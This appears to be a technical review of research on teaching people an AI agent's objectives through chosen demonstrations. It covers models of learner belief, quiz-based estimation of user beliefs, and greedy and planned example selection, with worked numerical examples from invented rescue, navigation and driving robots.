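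Lee and colleagues argue that people consider different alternatives from the ones the mechanical method generates. In their example, a user who has just seen the robot avoid mud expects it to go all the way round two mud patches, and is surprised when it drives straight through. The method doesn't generate that full detour, but it does generate a path that avoids mud at first and crosses it later, which no reward in this task would produce. It can therefore underrate an example by leaving out the alternative the user has in mind, or overrate one by counting alternatives that never occur to anybody.

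Lee and colleagues' own method samples weights from the user's estimated belief, plans the robot's route under each sample, and compares those routes with the real one. They tested it online with 216 people, who learned about the delivery robot and two other simulated agents and then predicted routes on new maps. On difficult maps, people who saw examples chosen this way found the best route 44% of the time, compared with 37% for people whose examples came from the mechanical method. On easy maps they did worse, at 83% compared with 90%. There was no significant difference overall, and the people taught with the new method reported more mental effort. Lee and colleagues suggest that the first few examples may have differed too much from what people expected. In the Bayesian calculation, a more unexpected example always moves belief further, so if they are right, the calculation overestimates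 how much people can learn from very unexpected examples.

The same experiment also supports the geometric picture. The researchers graded each test map by the share of weights the user might still believe in that would lead to the right answer. People got 86% right where that share was large, 71% where it was medium and 40% where it was small. They also felt less confident about the harder maps. The researchers assumed that every user had the same belief, knowing only whether each weight was positive or negative, so the results are evidence about people on average and can't show whether the picture fits any particular person.

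### Allowing for inexact learners

People can't check whether a path is exactly optimal, partly because they don't see the car's precise position and speed. Huang and colleagues therefore replace the strict test of optimality with a distance *d* between two paths. One is the path ξ that the user sees, and the other is ξₑ, the best path under hypothesis *e*. They measure this distance in three ways:

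- **Reward:** *d* = *R*ₑ(ξₑ) − *R*ₑ(ξ), the reward that the observed path would lose if *e* were true. This suits a user who has trouble comparing the total rewards of two paths.
- **Euclidean:** *d* = (1/*T*) Σ ‖*s*ₜ(ξₑ) − *s*ₜ(ξ)‖, the average gap between the states along the two paths over *T* time steps. This suits a user who can't tell apart paths that look alike.
- **Strategy:** *d* = 0 if both paths use the same manoeuvre, such as merging ahead of the other car, and infinity if they don't.

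A distance can then affect belief in two ways. In the *deleting* version, the likelihood is 1 if *d* is no more than a threshold τ and 0 otherwise. In the *down-weighting* version, the likelihood is proportional to exp(−λ*d*), so hypotheses with distant paths lose probability but are never ruled out. Exact inference is the deleting version with the reward distance and a threshold of zero.

The next table applies three of these rules to invented distances. The car merges ahead of another car, and the user considers three sets of weights.

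| Weights the user considers | Average distance | Exact | Deleting, τ = 5 | Down-weighting, λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true weights | 0 m | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Slightly more cautious: merges ahead, but a little wider | 1 m | 0 | 1 | 0.82 |
| Much more cautious: merges behind | 12 m | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |

The choice of distance matters because two paths can be close by one measure and far apart by another. Merging ahead of another car and merging behind it might earn nearly the same reward under some hypothesis, although the paths look very different. Two paths that both merge behind may differ by a metre but give very different impressions of the driver if one almost touches the other car.

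With the reward distance, the down-weighting rule is equivalent to an older method, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. The older method assumes that the demonstrator makes mistakes, while Huang and colleagues assume that the car drives perfectly and the observer is imprecise. Both assumptions give the same formula, so a good fit to people's answers couldn't show which is right.

### Comparing the models on people

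The deleting and down-weighting rules are the same for the strategy distance, which leaves five inexact models. Huang and colleagues used each of these to select a set of examples of the simulated car's driving, and used the exact model to select a sixth. They recruited 191 people online and gave each person one of the six sets. After excluding 30 who couldn't name the car's two possible goals at the end, they had 161 participants, or about 27 for each set.

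Participants then took the four-path prediction test in six new traffic scenes and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Each answer's score was its confidence rating, made negative if the answer was wrong.

The group shown examples chosen with the Euclidean distance and the deleting rule did best, scoring significantly higher than the exact-inference group (*p* = 0.025). Most of the other inexact models did little better than exact inference. The type of distance had a marginal effect (*p* = 0.07), with the reward distance performing worst. The choice between deleting and down-weighting made no clear difference. Huang and colleagues suggest that people may find it easier to track what is still possible than to maintain a full set of probabilities.

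Extra practice probably doesn't explain why the winning group did better, even though the exact model chose only one example and the others chose more. The number of examples people saw had almost no correlation with how well they did (*r* = 0.03).

The result is still fragile. The researchers had not predicted which of the five inexact models would do best, and they compared the top scorer with exact inference after seeing the scores. A standard correction for five comparisons would lower the significance threshold to *p* = 0.01. The top-scoring model was also not significantly better than choosing scenes at random (*p* = 0.23).

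Huang and colleagues did not take the values of τ and λ from data on people either. They chose them so that each model would benefit from several different examples, reasoning that people can be taught but need more than one. The study showed that one set of examples taught people better than another, which is indirect evidence of how their beliefs changed during the teaching.

### When the user misses the point

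All these models assume that the user takes in the example. Qian and colleagues drop that assumption in their personalised system, drawing on methods that tutoring software uses to track what students know. They add a *probability of comprehension*, *p*, and average two outcomes:

new belief = *p* × (belief after Bayes' rule) + (1 − *p*) × (old belief)

With *p* at 0.5, user P's belief in H1 after state A becomes 0.5 × 0.36 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.28, instead of 0.36. H2 ends at 0.30 and H3 at 0.42. P's actual belief in H1 is 0.36 if they understood the example and still 0.2 if they missed it, so 0.28 reflects the teacher's uncertainty more than P's belief.

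The system starts every user's *p* at 0.5 and, after each quiz, resets it to the share of all questions so far that the user has answered correctly. This is easy to calculate, but it mixes up paying attention with having correct beliefs. A user can pay close attention and still answer wrongly because of a mistaken belief, and the teacher is there to help such users. If P answers one question in four correctly, the system sets *p* to 0.25 and predicts that state A will raise H1 only to 0.24. If P gets every question wrong, *p* is 0, and the system predicts that no example will have any effect until P answers something correctly. Someone who already knew the robot's habits would get a high *p* without having learned anything from the examples.

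*Modeling human learning of demonstration-based explanations for user-centric explainable AI* (Jayaraman, Steinfeld and colleagues) builds the user's ability into the half-space instead. Given a constraint such as "mud is at least as bad as two steps", the model spreads a share *u* of the likelihood, called the *understanding factor*, evenly over the weights that satisfy it. The remaining 1 − *u* goes to the weights that violate the constraint and falls off exponentially with distance from the boundary. When *u* is 1, the user rules out every weight that violates the constraint, as in exact inference. When *u* is 0.8, the user still considers some wrong weights possible, mostly ones that nearly satisfy the constraint. A user who has half understood the detour might then believe that mud is as bad as one and a half steps, but would be unlikely to believe that the robot likes mud.

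The understanding factor, *u*, rises after each test with feedback, by an amount that depends on whether the user answered correctly. It returns to its starting value when the teacher moves on to a new concept. For one participant in a closed-loop study, Jayaraman and colleagues set the starting value at 0.75 and the increase at 0.10 for a right answer and 0.15 for a wrong one. A single wrong answer followed by a correction would therefore raise *u* to 0.90. The larger increase after a wrong answer is plausible because the user then has something to correct.

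With suitable settings, the simulated learners' final test scores were close to those of the real people they imitated, including one who struggled with the first concept and then did very well. But the researchers adjusted the settings by hand for each person until the scores matched. With up to three adjustable numbers per person and a final test of six questions, a close match isn't surprising. The evidence would be stronger if settings fitted to a person's early answers predicted the later ones.

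### Inferring a reward or copying the behaviour

People who copy the most similar example, as many of Lage and colleagues' participants said they did, don't reason about rewards. The researchers' model of such a person therefore has no hypothesis set. It treats each state as a point in a network, with stronger links between more similar states, and spreads the known actions along the links. To predict the action in a new state, it averages over the neighbouring states, weighted by similarity. If a new scene has a link of strength 0.8 to a scene where the robot went to the fire and a link of 0.2 to one where it went to the hospital, the model gives "fire" a probability of 0.8.

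A copier generalises very differently from user P. State A lowered P's expectation of "fire" in the debris scene from 0.7 to 0.46, because P had become more inclined to think that the robot does the nearest task first. For a copier, the same example mainly affects expectations in scenes that look like state A. A single well-chosen example can correct a wrong idea about priorities in someone who infers rewards, but a copier needs examples varied enough that every new scene resembles one of them.

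When each learner in Lage and colleagues' simulations had examples chosen to suit it, the reward learner reproduced the agent's policy more accurately on the coloured grid, and the copier was more accurate in the HIV task and a small version of Pac-Man. Examples that suited the other learner usually lowered accuracy, as in the grid results given earlier, but in Pac-Man the reward learner did about as well with the copier's examples as with its own. Matching the examples to the way people reasoned helped the human participants in only some cases.

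Huang and colleagues also came to doubt the reward model, because participants who had seen only one manoeuvre in a type of scene tended to expect it every time. They suggest that people may learn some of the policy directly or use features that the designers left out. People might instead reason in two stages, first guessing the manoeuvre and then picking the most likely path of that kind.

### Knowing that someone is teaching you

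Users of these systems know that they are looking at teaching material, and may wonder why they are seeing this particular example. Qian and Unhelkar define the likelihood in words as how strongly the user would expect to receive the instruction from the teacher if *e* were true. Taken literally, that involves two probabilities:

Pr(*I* | *e*) = Pr(teacher picks *s* | *e*) × πₑ(*a* | *s*)

The implementation keeps only the second factor. Omitting the first is harmless if the user thinks the scenes are random, because the first factor is then the same for every hypothesis and cancels out. It makes a difference if the user expects the teacher to be helpful.

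Suppose P believes that the teacher could have shown only two scenes, state A or the one in which debris is nearest and there is no patient. If the robot put patients first (H2), a helpful teacher would show state A, where only H2 leads to the patient. If it did the nearest task first (H3), the teacher would show the debris scene, where only H3 leads to the debris. If it put fires first (H1), either scene would rule out one rival, and the teacher might as well toss a coin. With invented numbers for these choices, the calculation becomes:

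| Hypothesis | Old belief | Teacher picks state A | Robot goes to the fire | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1: fire first (true) | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.56 |
| H2: patient first | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.28 |
| H3: nearest task first | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.17 |

P now ends up assigning the truth a probability of 0.56 instead of 0.36, and H3 falls instead of rising, because P reasons that a teacher with a nearest-task robot would have shown the debris scene. The same reasoning would move P away from the truth if the robot really did do the nearest task first and the teacher showed state A only to address P's belief about patients first.

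There is evidence that people choose informative examples when they teach. *Showing versus Doing*, by Ho, Littman and colleagues, presents a Bayesian model of teaching by demonstration, which predicts that people perform a task differently when they are showing it to someone than when they are just doing it. In two experiments, participants changed their behaviour as the model predicted. Standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithms also learned better from demonstrations meant to teach than from people just doing the task.

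Learners would be sensible to expect this of a teacher, but those experiments concern human demonstrators, and users may not expect the same of an algorithm. If they do, that might help explain the result of Huang and colleagues' study. Someone who had seen the car merge ahead every time could reasonably have assumed that a good teacher would have shown any exceptions.

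## How can the teacher find out what this user believes?

The simplest method would be to ask users what they think the robot is trying to do. Qian and colleagues found such answers hard for users to give and hard to convert into probabilities, though they still consider the approach worth exploring in future work. Their program, Personalized Policy Summarization (PPS), instead shows the user a picture of the task in some state and asks, "What do you think the robot will do in this scenario?" The user picks one action from a list.

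The teacher can use a user's prediction of the agent's action directly, because every candidate policy already gives a probability for each action in the state shown. A quiz question is also an instruction with the action left out, so the teacher can use the same screen for both.

### Tracking what a student knows

Tutoring software has long used students' answers to estimate what they know. *Knowledge Tracing in the ACT Programming Tutor* describes a program that helps students write short pieces of code. The program contains several hundred programming rules and works through each exercise step by step with the student. It estimates the probability that the student has learned each rule and updates that estimate whenever the student has an opportunity to apply the rule. Qian and colleagues took ideas from this research, including *Knowledge tracing* by Corbett and Anderson (1994).

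The usual version, Bayesian knowledge tracing, treats each skill as either mastered or not. It uses four probabilities: that the student has the skill at the start, that they learn it at any given opportunity, that they slip (answer wrongly despite having it), and that they guess correctly without it. Suppose a student has a 0.5 chance of knowing a rule, a 0.1 chance of slipping if they know it, and a 0.2 chance of guessing correctly if they don't. After a correct answer, the probability that they know the rule is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or about 0.82. After a wrong answer, it is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.40), or about 0.11. If the student also has a 0.1 chance of learning the rule from the exercise, these figures rise to 0.84 and 0.20.

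Knowledge tracing works well for deciding whether a student needs more practice, but it doesn't show what a mistaken user believes instead. In state B, a new scene from the invented rescue example, debris is nearest and a fire and a patient are both farther off. The robot goes to the fire. User P will most likely predict that it goes to the patient, and user Q that it goes to the debris. Knowledge tracing would record one wrong answer for each and treat them alike. With a hypothesis set, the teacher can use the difference between their wrong answers.

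### Choosing what to ask

PPS starts with the same probability for every hypothesis, 1/3 in this example. It measures the uncertainty in this estimate by its *entropy*, −Σ *b*(*e*) log₂ *b*(*e*), in bits. Three equally probable hypotheses have an entropy of log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. If one hypothesis had all the probability, the entropy would be 0.

Before asking about a state, the program works out what its estimate would be after each possible answer. It then averages the entropies of those estimates, giving more weight to the likelier answers:

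average entropy left = Σ Pr(answer) × (entropy of the estimate after that answer)

This average is the *conditional entropy* of the hypothesis given the answer, and PPS asks about the state where it is lowest.

In state B, the three hypotheses predict three different actions. Suppose a user who holds a hypothesis gives the answer it predicts with probability 0.9 and each of the other two with probability 0.05. If the user answers "patient", the estimate becomes 0.05 for "fire first" (H1), 0.90 for "patient first" (H2) and 0.05 for "nearest task first" (H3). The entropy of this estimate is 0.57 bits. It would be the same after either of the other answers, so the average is also 0.57 bits.

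State A, where the fire is nearest and the patient is farther off, is a worse question. It has only two answers, and each hypothesis gives one a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1. The answer "patient" would point clearly to H2 and leave 0.87 bits of uncertainty. But "fire", which has a probability of 0.63, would leave H1 and H3 tied at 0.47 each, with 1.24 bits of uncertainty.

| Scene in the question | What H1, H2 and H3 predict | Average entropy left |
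|---|---|---|
| Fire nearest, no patient | fire, fire, fire | 1.58 bits |
| State A: fire nearest, patient farther off | fire, patient, fire | 1.11 bits |
| State B: debris nearest, fire and patient farther off | fire, patient, debris | 0.57 bits |

The best question depends on the teacher's current estimate of what the user believes. If the teacher were already sure that the user didn't believe H2, asking about state A would be useless, because H1 and H3 both predict "fire" there. Asking about state B would still distinguish H1 from H3.

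One question is not enough for longer lists of candidates. Qian and colleagues' rescue and navigation robots each have five actions, so two answers can distinguish at most 25 candidates. That might be enough for the 24 rescue policies if users never made mistakes, but not for the 32 navigation policies. The researchers therefore group questions into quizzes, usually of four, and choose each question based on the user's earlier answers in the same quiz.

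### Turning answers into an estimate

PPS assumes that the user picks one hypothesis at random at the start of each quiz, with probability proportional to their belief in it, and uses it for every answer. User P would answer half of all quizzes as someone who expects the robot to go to patients first. People probably don't do this, but the assumption makes the calculation easy. The program finds the hypothesis that best explains the whole quiz and treats that hypothesis as a single observation of what the user believes.

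It combines these observations using a *Dirichlet distribution*, a standard way to represent uncertainty about a set of probabilities that add up to 1. The parameters of this distribution work roughly like counts. PPS sets the parameter for hypothesis *e* to *m* · *b*(*e*) + 1, where *b* is the current estimate, and adds 1 for the hypothesis that the quiz pointed to. It then takes the most probable set of probabilities as its new estimate, which simplifies to

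*b*′(*e*) = (*m* · *b*(*e*) + *z*(*e*)) / (*m* + 1)

where *z*(*e*) is 1 for the hypothesis that the quiz pointed to and 0 for the others. Qian and colleagues chose *m* = 2 on the basis of trial simulations, so the old estimate counts for two thirds of the new one and the latest quiz for one third. The next table follows user P, whose actual belief is 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, through three quizzes.

| | Quiz points to | H1 | H2 | H3 |
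|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| After quiz 1 | H2 | 0.22 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| After quiz 2 | H3 | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| After quiz 3 | H2 | 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

The final estimate is close to P's belief, but partly by luck. If the same three results had come in the order H2, H2, H3, the estimate for H2 would have been 0.47, and in the order H3, H2, H2 it would have been 0.65. More quizzes don't remove this noise, because the latest quiz always counts for a third. If a user holds a hypothesis with probability 0.7, then under the update rule the estimate keeps varying around 0.7 with a standard deviation of about 0.2, even if every quiz identifies the right hypothesis. But the teacher is trying to change the user's belief, so it makes sense for older answers to count less.

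The rule also doesn't account for how strongly the answers in a quiz support the most probable hypothesis. If P answers "patient" in state B and then in state A, the probability of H2 within that quiz is 0.99. If P instead answers "fire" in state A, the probability is only 0.5, but H2 is still the most probable hypothesis, and PPS updates its estimate by the same amount.

### Results with simulated users

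With simulated users, the researchers can compare the estimate with the true belief. They gave each simulated user 50 quizzes of four questions, with no teaching in between. The estimate was acceptable after about three quizzes, and the researchers report that it moved closer to the true belief with further questions.

However, these simulated users answered by drawing a policy at random according to their beliefs, much as PPS assumes. The researchers also built a simulated user that always answers from the policy it believes in most, so every quiz would point to the same policy. By the update rule, with 24 candidates, PPS's estimate for that policy would be 0.72 after three quizzes and 0.92 after six, and would keep rising towards 1 even if the user's belief in it was only 0.7. PPS would therefore overestimate the certainty of a person who consistently answers with their best guess.

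Even three quizzes take a noticeable amount of a user's time. In a later study with 30 students, Qian and colleagues asked participants how they would divide their time between watching examples and answering questions. Sixteen wanted to spend a quarter of it on questions, and eight wanted half. Participants weren't told the right answers, but one still found the quizzes useful as "more of a sanity check".

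### Results with people

In the online study of 33 people mentioned earlier, Qian and colleagues gave participants a known belief by describing the robot's aim in words. For the navigation task, they told participants that the robot would go to the closest door but avoid door 4. For the rescue task, they said it would put out the fire, clear the trash, pick up medicine and then deliver the first-aid kit. Each description matched one policy on the candidate list. PPS had no access to the description and had to identify the policy from three quizzes of four questions.

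| | Rescue | Navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate policies | 24 | 32 |
| PPS found the assigned policy | 12 people | 2 people |
| PPS found a near match | 7 people | 12 people |
| Neither | 14 people | 19 people |
| States where the near match and the assigned policy agree | 95.81% | 96.47% |
| Participants' answers that matched the description | 9.09 of 12 | 5.97 of 12 |

Picking a policy at random from the list would give the assigned one for about one participant in each task. The 12 exact matches in the rescue task are far above that, but the two in navigation are not. In navigation, PPS was right or nearly right for 14 people, compared with about two for random picks. So the quizzes narrowed down the possibilities in both tasks, but in navigation they rarely distinguished the assigned policy from its closest neighbour.

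Those two navigation policies differ in only about 14 of the 400 states. A question can distinguish them only if it uses one of those states, and then a single careless answer can point to the wrong policy. Confusing them may not matter much for teaching, since a user who believes either will predict the same action almost everywhere. PPS found neither policy for 19 people, which is a bigger concern.

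It is hard to say how many of those 19 cases were mistakes by PPS, because the researchers had no independent record of what participants believed. On average, participants' own answers matched the description on only half of the navigation questions. If someone misread the description, or read it and expected something else, PPS might have identified their belief correctly, but the case would still have counted as a failure because that belief differed from the assigned policy.

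Qian and colleagues suggest that some participants weren't paying attention and that others needed more detailed guidance about individual actions. The second explanation fits the way the robots move. When the rescue robot has to go both up and to the right, it always goes right first, and the navigation robot drives forward before it turns whenever both would help. Neither pattern follows from the sentence participants had read, so someone who knew exactly where the robot was going could still pick the wrong first move.

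The researchers also take the low scores as evidence that describing the robot's objective in words isn't enough to give users correct beliefs about it. This seems right when users read a one-sentence description of the goal and then answer questions about single moves, but the study didn't test a fuller description that also covered those habits.

### Estimating the weights directly

Lee and colleagues estimate the user's belief about the reward weights themselves. In their tests, the user predicts the robot's entire route through a new map. If the route is wrong, the program compares it with the correct one and works out which weights would make the user's route the better of the two. These weights form a half-space, as with a demonstration. Narayan uses the same method and distinguishes between the constraints the teacher expects a user to have learned from a demonstration and those that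 reflect what the user has shown in a test.

A demonstration and a user's test answer can contradict each other. The earlier delivery robot showed that the mud penalty is at most that of four steps. Suppose the user then faces a similar choice in a test and takes the four-step detour, which implies that they believe the penalty is at least that of four steps. These two half-spaces overlap only at their shared boundary, so exact inference would leave almost no candidate beliefs. Lee (2024), in *Improving the Transparency of Agent Decision Making to Humans Using Demonstrations*, gives this as one of two reasons for abandoning his earlier exact model. The other is that people's inferences are approximate anyway.

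The particle filter avoids the problem by softening each half-space. When a new constraint arrives, particles that satisfy it keep their full probability, while the program multiplies the probability of each particle that violates it by

exp(κ · μᵀ*x*)

Here *x* is the particle's position on the sphere of possible weights and μ is the direction that points straight into the half-space. The product μᵀ*x* is 0 at the boundary and falls to −1 at the point on the sphere farthest from the half-space. The number κ sets how harsh the update is. At 0, constraints would have no effect, and very large values would bring back exact inference. Lee chose 2 by trial. The program then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

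The next table applies this to three equally probable particles. All three give recharging a weight of 0.

| What the user might believe about mud | Factor from the demonstration | Factor from the user's answer | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| It costs as much as three steps (true) | 1 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| It costs as much as ten steps | 0.75 | 1 | 0.38 |
| It is worth as much as three steps cost | 1 | 0.34 | 0.18 |

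Exact inference would have given all three a probability of 0. In the softened version, the demonstration alone lowers the probability of "ten steps" to 0.27, and the user's answer raises it to 0.38. The probability that the user thinks the robot likes mud falls the most, because a user who believed that would be unlikely to go out of their way to avoid mud.

If the particles start out spread evenly over the sphere, a single constraint with a κ of 2 raises the share that satisfies it from 50% to about 70%. This share is the same quantity as the understanding factor of Jayaraman and colleagues, who used starting values between 0.75 and 0.95 to imitate four real participants. Compared with those values, Lee's setting is a slightly conservative estimate of how much people learn from each constraint.

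### Keeping up with a changing belief

Lee's program redraws its particles only when a few of them hold nearly all the probability. Redrawing after every update would bunch the particles so tightly that the estimate couldn't follow a change in the user's belief. The program also shifts each new particle slightly at random, so the filter can include weights that were not in the original sample. It varies the number of particles too, since a complicated spread of beliefs needs more of them than a simple one.

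Sometimes a user's answer contradicts almost every particle in the filter. For example, a user who seemed to understand the mud penalty might draw a route that makes sense only if the robot is rewarded for crossing mud. Every particle then violates the new constraint, so multiplying and rescaling barely changes their relative probabilities. When the total probability before rescaling drops below a threshold, the program adds a new batch of particles, drawn mainly from the half-space that fits the answer. Lee borrowed the idea from robot navigation, where a robot must work out its position again after someone moves it without warning.

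### Comparison with a fixed list

Lee and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that methods with a fixed list of candidates, such as Huang and colleagues', depend heavily on the initial sample and may approach the true reward more slowly. PPS also uses a fixed list, of 24 or 32 policies. It responds quickly to surprising answers because it can shift a third of its estimate to a different policy after every quiz, but that policy must already be on the list.

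The particle filter still relies on a list of precomputed policies. To predict what a user with certain weights would expect, the program needs the best policy for those weights, and computing one for every particle during a lesson would take too long. Lee computed the policies for 2,500 sets of weights in advance, and for each particle the program uses the policy whose weights are closest.

That is manageable with three features, where 2,500 points lie roughly four degrees apart on the sphere. With five features, as in the driving task, the same spacing would take about a million points, each with its own policy. Using a short list of policies avoids the need for so many points.

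There is little direct evidence about which method estimates real users' beliefs more accurately. Lee and colleagues tested their filter as part of a complete teaching system and measured how well people predicted the robot's behaviour afterwards. They didn't compare the particles with a separate measure of what participants believed. Narayan used the filter to represent learners as a group and prepared one fixed set of lessons for everybody, so that study doesn't show how well the filter tracks an individual's beliefs either.

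## How does the teacher choose the next instruction?

After estimating the user's belief, the teacher has to decide what to show. Any of the rescue robot's 3,200 states could serve as an instruction, and Huang and colleagues' driving simulator offers 21,216 traffic scenes. Their teacher shows at most ten, so the rule for choosing them matters a great deal.

### Ranking states by importance

Some rules need no model of the user. The best known ranks states by how much the agent's choice matters there:

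importance(*s*) = max *Q*(*s*, *a*) − min *Q*(*s*, *a*)

As before, *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the total discounted reward the agent can expect after taking action *a* in state *s*. A state is important if *Q* is much lower for the worst action there than for the best one.

*HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) uses this measure in a program that summarizes an agent's behavior. The program runs the agent in simulation and keeps a short list of states. It replaces the least important state on the list whenever the agent reaches a more important one, as *From Actions to Words* (2025) explains. It also keeps the steps around each state, so the user sees a short clip. People who watched these summaries judged agents' capabilities better than those who watched baseline summaries.

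Important states often resemble each other. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applied the formula to Pac-Man and found that he was right beside the food or close to a ghost in the important states. To avoid filling the list with similar states, Amir and Amir's second version compares each new state with the most similar one on the list and replaces that one if the new state is more important. A less important state can then stay on the list because nothing else there looks like it. This change improved people's judgements further.

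A more basic weakness for teaching an objective is that the formula can give a high score to a state that teaches a person little. Suppose the rescue robot is beside the pond and can reach the fire by two routes, each worth 9, while entering the water is worth −10 (invented numbers). The importance of this state is 19. In state A, where the fire is nearest and the patient is farther off, going to the fire might be worth 9 and going to the patient 8, so the importance is only 1. Yet a person would learn more about the robot's priorities from its choice in state A, because hardly anyone expects a robot to drive into a pond.

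*I Don't Think So* (2021) describes a variant that subtracts the second-best action value from the best. This gives 0 for the pond and 1 for state A, which is a better ranking for this purpose. But as Qian and Unhelkar point out, importance depends only on the task and the agent's policy, so every user still gets the same examples.

*I Don't Think So* compares two agents by showing scenes in which their policies disagree. If the second policy were the one a particular user expected the first agent to follow, the same method would find the scenes where that user was wrong.

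### Taking the best example now

Huang and colleagues' teacher uses its model of the learner to calculate, for every traffic scene, how strongly the learner would believe in the true reward after seeing the car drive there. It shows the scene that would raise this belief most, then repeats the calculation from the new belief. It stops after ten examples or when no scene would raise the belief further. This method is *greedy*, meaning that it always takes the largest immediate gain.

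Ten rounds of greedy selection take about 212,000 evaluations, far fewer than the roughly 5 × 10³⁶ possible sets of ten scenes. The method could still choose badly, but Huang and colleagues argue that it comes close to the best possible choice when the user learns by deleting hypotheses and starts with all of them equally probable. Under the deletion rule, an example removes the same wrong hypotheses whenever the teacher shows it. Earlier examples may already have removed some of them, so showing it later can't achieve more than showing it at the start.

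Mathematicians call this kind of diminishing return *submodularity*. A theorem by Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher, which Huang and colleagues cite, guarantees that a greedy choice then achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best set of the same size would. An invented example with six wrong hypotheses shows how a greedy choice can do worse than the best set.

| Example | Wrong hypotheses it deletes |
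|---|---|
| L | 1, 2, 3 |
| M | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| R | 4, 5, 6 |

A greedy teacher shows example M first because it rules out the most wrong hypotheses. Whichever example the teacher shows next, one wrong hypothesis remains, whereas L and R together would have ruled out all six.

Greedy selection deleted 83% as many hypotheses as the best set would have, which is above the guarantee. But the user now divides their belief equally between the truth and one error, so their belief in the truth is 0.5 instead of 1. The guarantee applies only to the number of deleted hypotheses, and belief in the truth can fall much further short of its best value. With 32 equally probable candidates, the theorem alone would allow greedy selection to leave belief in the truth at 1/12 when the best set would have raised it to 1.

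*Understanding the Role of Adaptivity in Machine Teaching* (2018) proves a bound of this kind for a different learner, one who holds a single hypothesis at a time and prefers some replacements to others. Its greedy teacher picks the example that leaves the fewest hypotheses the learner might choose over the true one.

### Belief in the truth or correct predictions

A user can hold a false belief that almost always gives the right prediction. Qian and Unhelkar therefore aim to raise the number of correct predictions instead of the probability of the true hypothesis. They apply their measure of user knowledge, the share of states predicted correctly, to each hypothesis *e*:

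*K*ₑ = (1 / |*S*|) × (number of states in which πₑ(*s*) = π(*s*))

Here |*S*| is the number of states. The teacher's payoff from an instruction is the average of these shares, weighted by the user's new belief:

payoff = Σ *b*′(*e*) · *K*ₑ

User P's payoff is the average over the four rescue scenes discussed earlier, and state A raised that average from 0.6 to 0.68. "Patient first" (H2) and "nearest task first" (H3) are each right in two of those scenes.

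H2 and H3 are equally bad in that example, so raising belief in the truth is equivalent to raising the payoff. The two goals can conflict when some errors are worse than others. Suppose a user has the same three probabilities as P, but one wrong hypothesis predicts 96% of states correctly and the other only 50%. For each wrong hypothesis, the teacher has one example that counts against it, with the same likelihoods of 0.9 and 0.1 as before.

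| What the teacher shows | Truth | Near miss | Bad error | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| Example against the near miss | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Example against the bad error | 0.27 | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

A teacher that maximised belief in the truth would choose the example that counts against the near miss, and this would leave the user worse at predicting the robot than before the lesson. A near miss this good is plausible, since the near matches found through Qian and colleagues' quizzes agreed with the assigned policies in about 96% of states.

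A weakness of the payoff is that it counts every state equally. If the 4% of states that the near miss gets wrong are the ones in which the robot reverses towards someone standing behind it, a score of 0.95 is too high.

### Planning several instructions ahead

Qian and Unhelkar also replace greedy choice with planning by treating teaching as its own Markov decision process (MDP), the *Teaching MDP*. Its state is the user's belief, its actions are the possible instructions, and its reward is the payoff above. Bayes' rule determines the transitions by giving the belief that follows from each instruction. A solution to this MDP is a teaching policy, which gives an instruction for every belief the user might hold.

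There are infinitely many possible beliefs, so the program can't work out an entry for each one in advance. It uses *Monte Carlo tree search*, a method that explores possible futures by sampling them. The root of the tree is the user's starting belief, for example an equal probability for every hypothesis. Each branch is an instruction, and it leads to the belief that the instruction would produce. The program repeats four steps:

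1. **Selection.** It moves down the tree along branches that have done well so far, with some visits to branches it has rarely tried.
2. **Expansion.** It adds an instruction that it hasn't yet tried at that point, together with the resulting belief.
3. **Simulation.** It plays out further instructions from there and records the payoff.
4. **Backpropagation.** It uses the result to update the average score of every branch on the path.

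When it has done this often enough, it shows the user the instruction with the best record.

Planning ahead can work better than choosing greedily when examples overlap, as with L, M and R. A program that looked two instructions ahead would find that L and R together delete everything, although neither is the best first choice. Planning also helps when one instruction limits the next. For example, the five steps in each of Qian and Unhelkar's lessons must follow a single route. A greedy program would start the lesson in the most informative single state, such as a fork between the fire and the patient, even if the robot then drove straight on for four squares. A lesson that started a little earlier might include both that fork and another one.

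Qian and Unhelkar also want to plan the order of instructions, because they think some might be more effective early on. In their model of the user, however, the order affects only how soon the user improves. Bayes' rule multiplies the old belief by one likelihood per instruction, and the product is the same in any order. For the order to change the final belief, the model would need a learner who finds some examples easier to understand after seeing others.

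In tests on simulated users, the planner did better than importance ranking, Huang and colleagues' method and random choice in all three robot tasks when it had the correct model of the user. Qian and Unhelkar report that the planner was also robust when the model was wrong.

The planner treats its estimate of the user's belief as correct at every moment. It starts from a prior and calculates how each instruction should change it, without using the user's quiz answers. Its instructions therefore suit a particular person only as well as the prior does. Qian and Unhelkar left information-gathering to later work, and PPS does it with quizzes.

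Choudhury and colleagues, in the volume edited by Alon and colleagues, plan with a different payoff, which is the probability of an action under the true reward divided by its average probability under rewards sampled from the user's estimated belief. In the example, this ratio is 1.8 for user P and state A, the same factor by which P's belief in the truth increased. The program samples new rewards each time, so it doesn't need a fixed list of candidates. In simulation, it came closer to the agent's real policy than the baselines did.

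### When does it help to know the user?

Modelling each user's beliefs is worthwhile only if different users need different examples. Users P and Q are equally unsure of "fire first" (H1), but P leans towards "patient first" and Q towards "nearest task first". The teacher has three scenes it can show, and the robot goes to the fire in each.

| Instruction | Errors it counts against | P's belief in H1 | Q's belief in H1 |
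|---|---|---|---|
| State A: fire nearest, patient farther off | Patient first | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| State D: debris nearest, fire farther off, no patient | Nearest task first | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| State C: patient nearest, fire farther off | Both | 0.69 | 0.69 |

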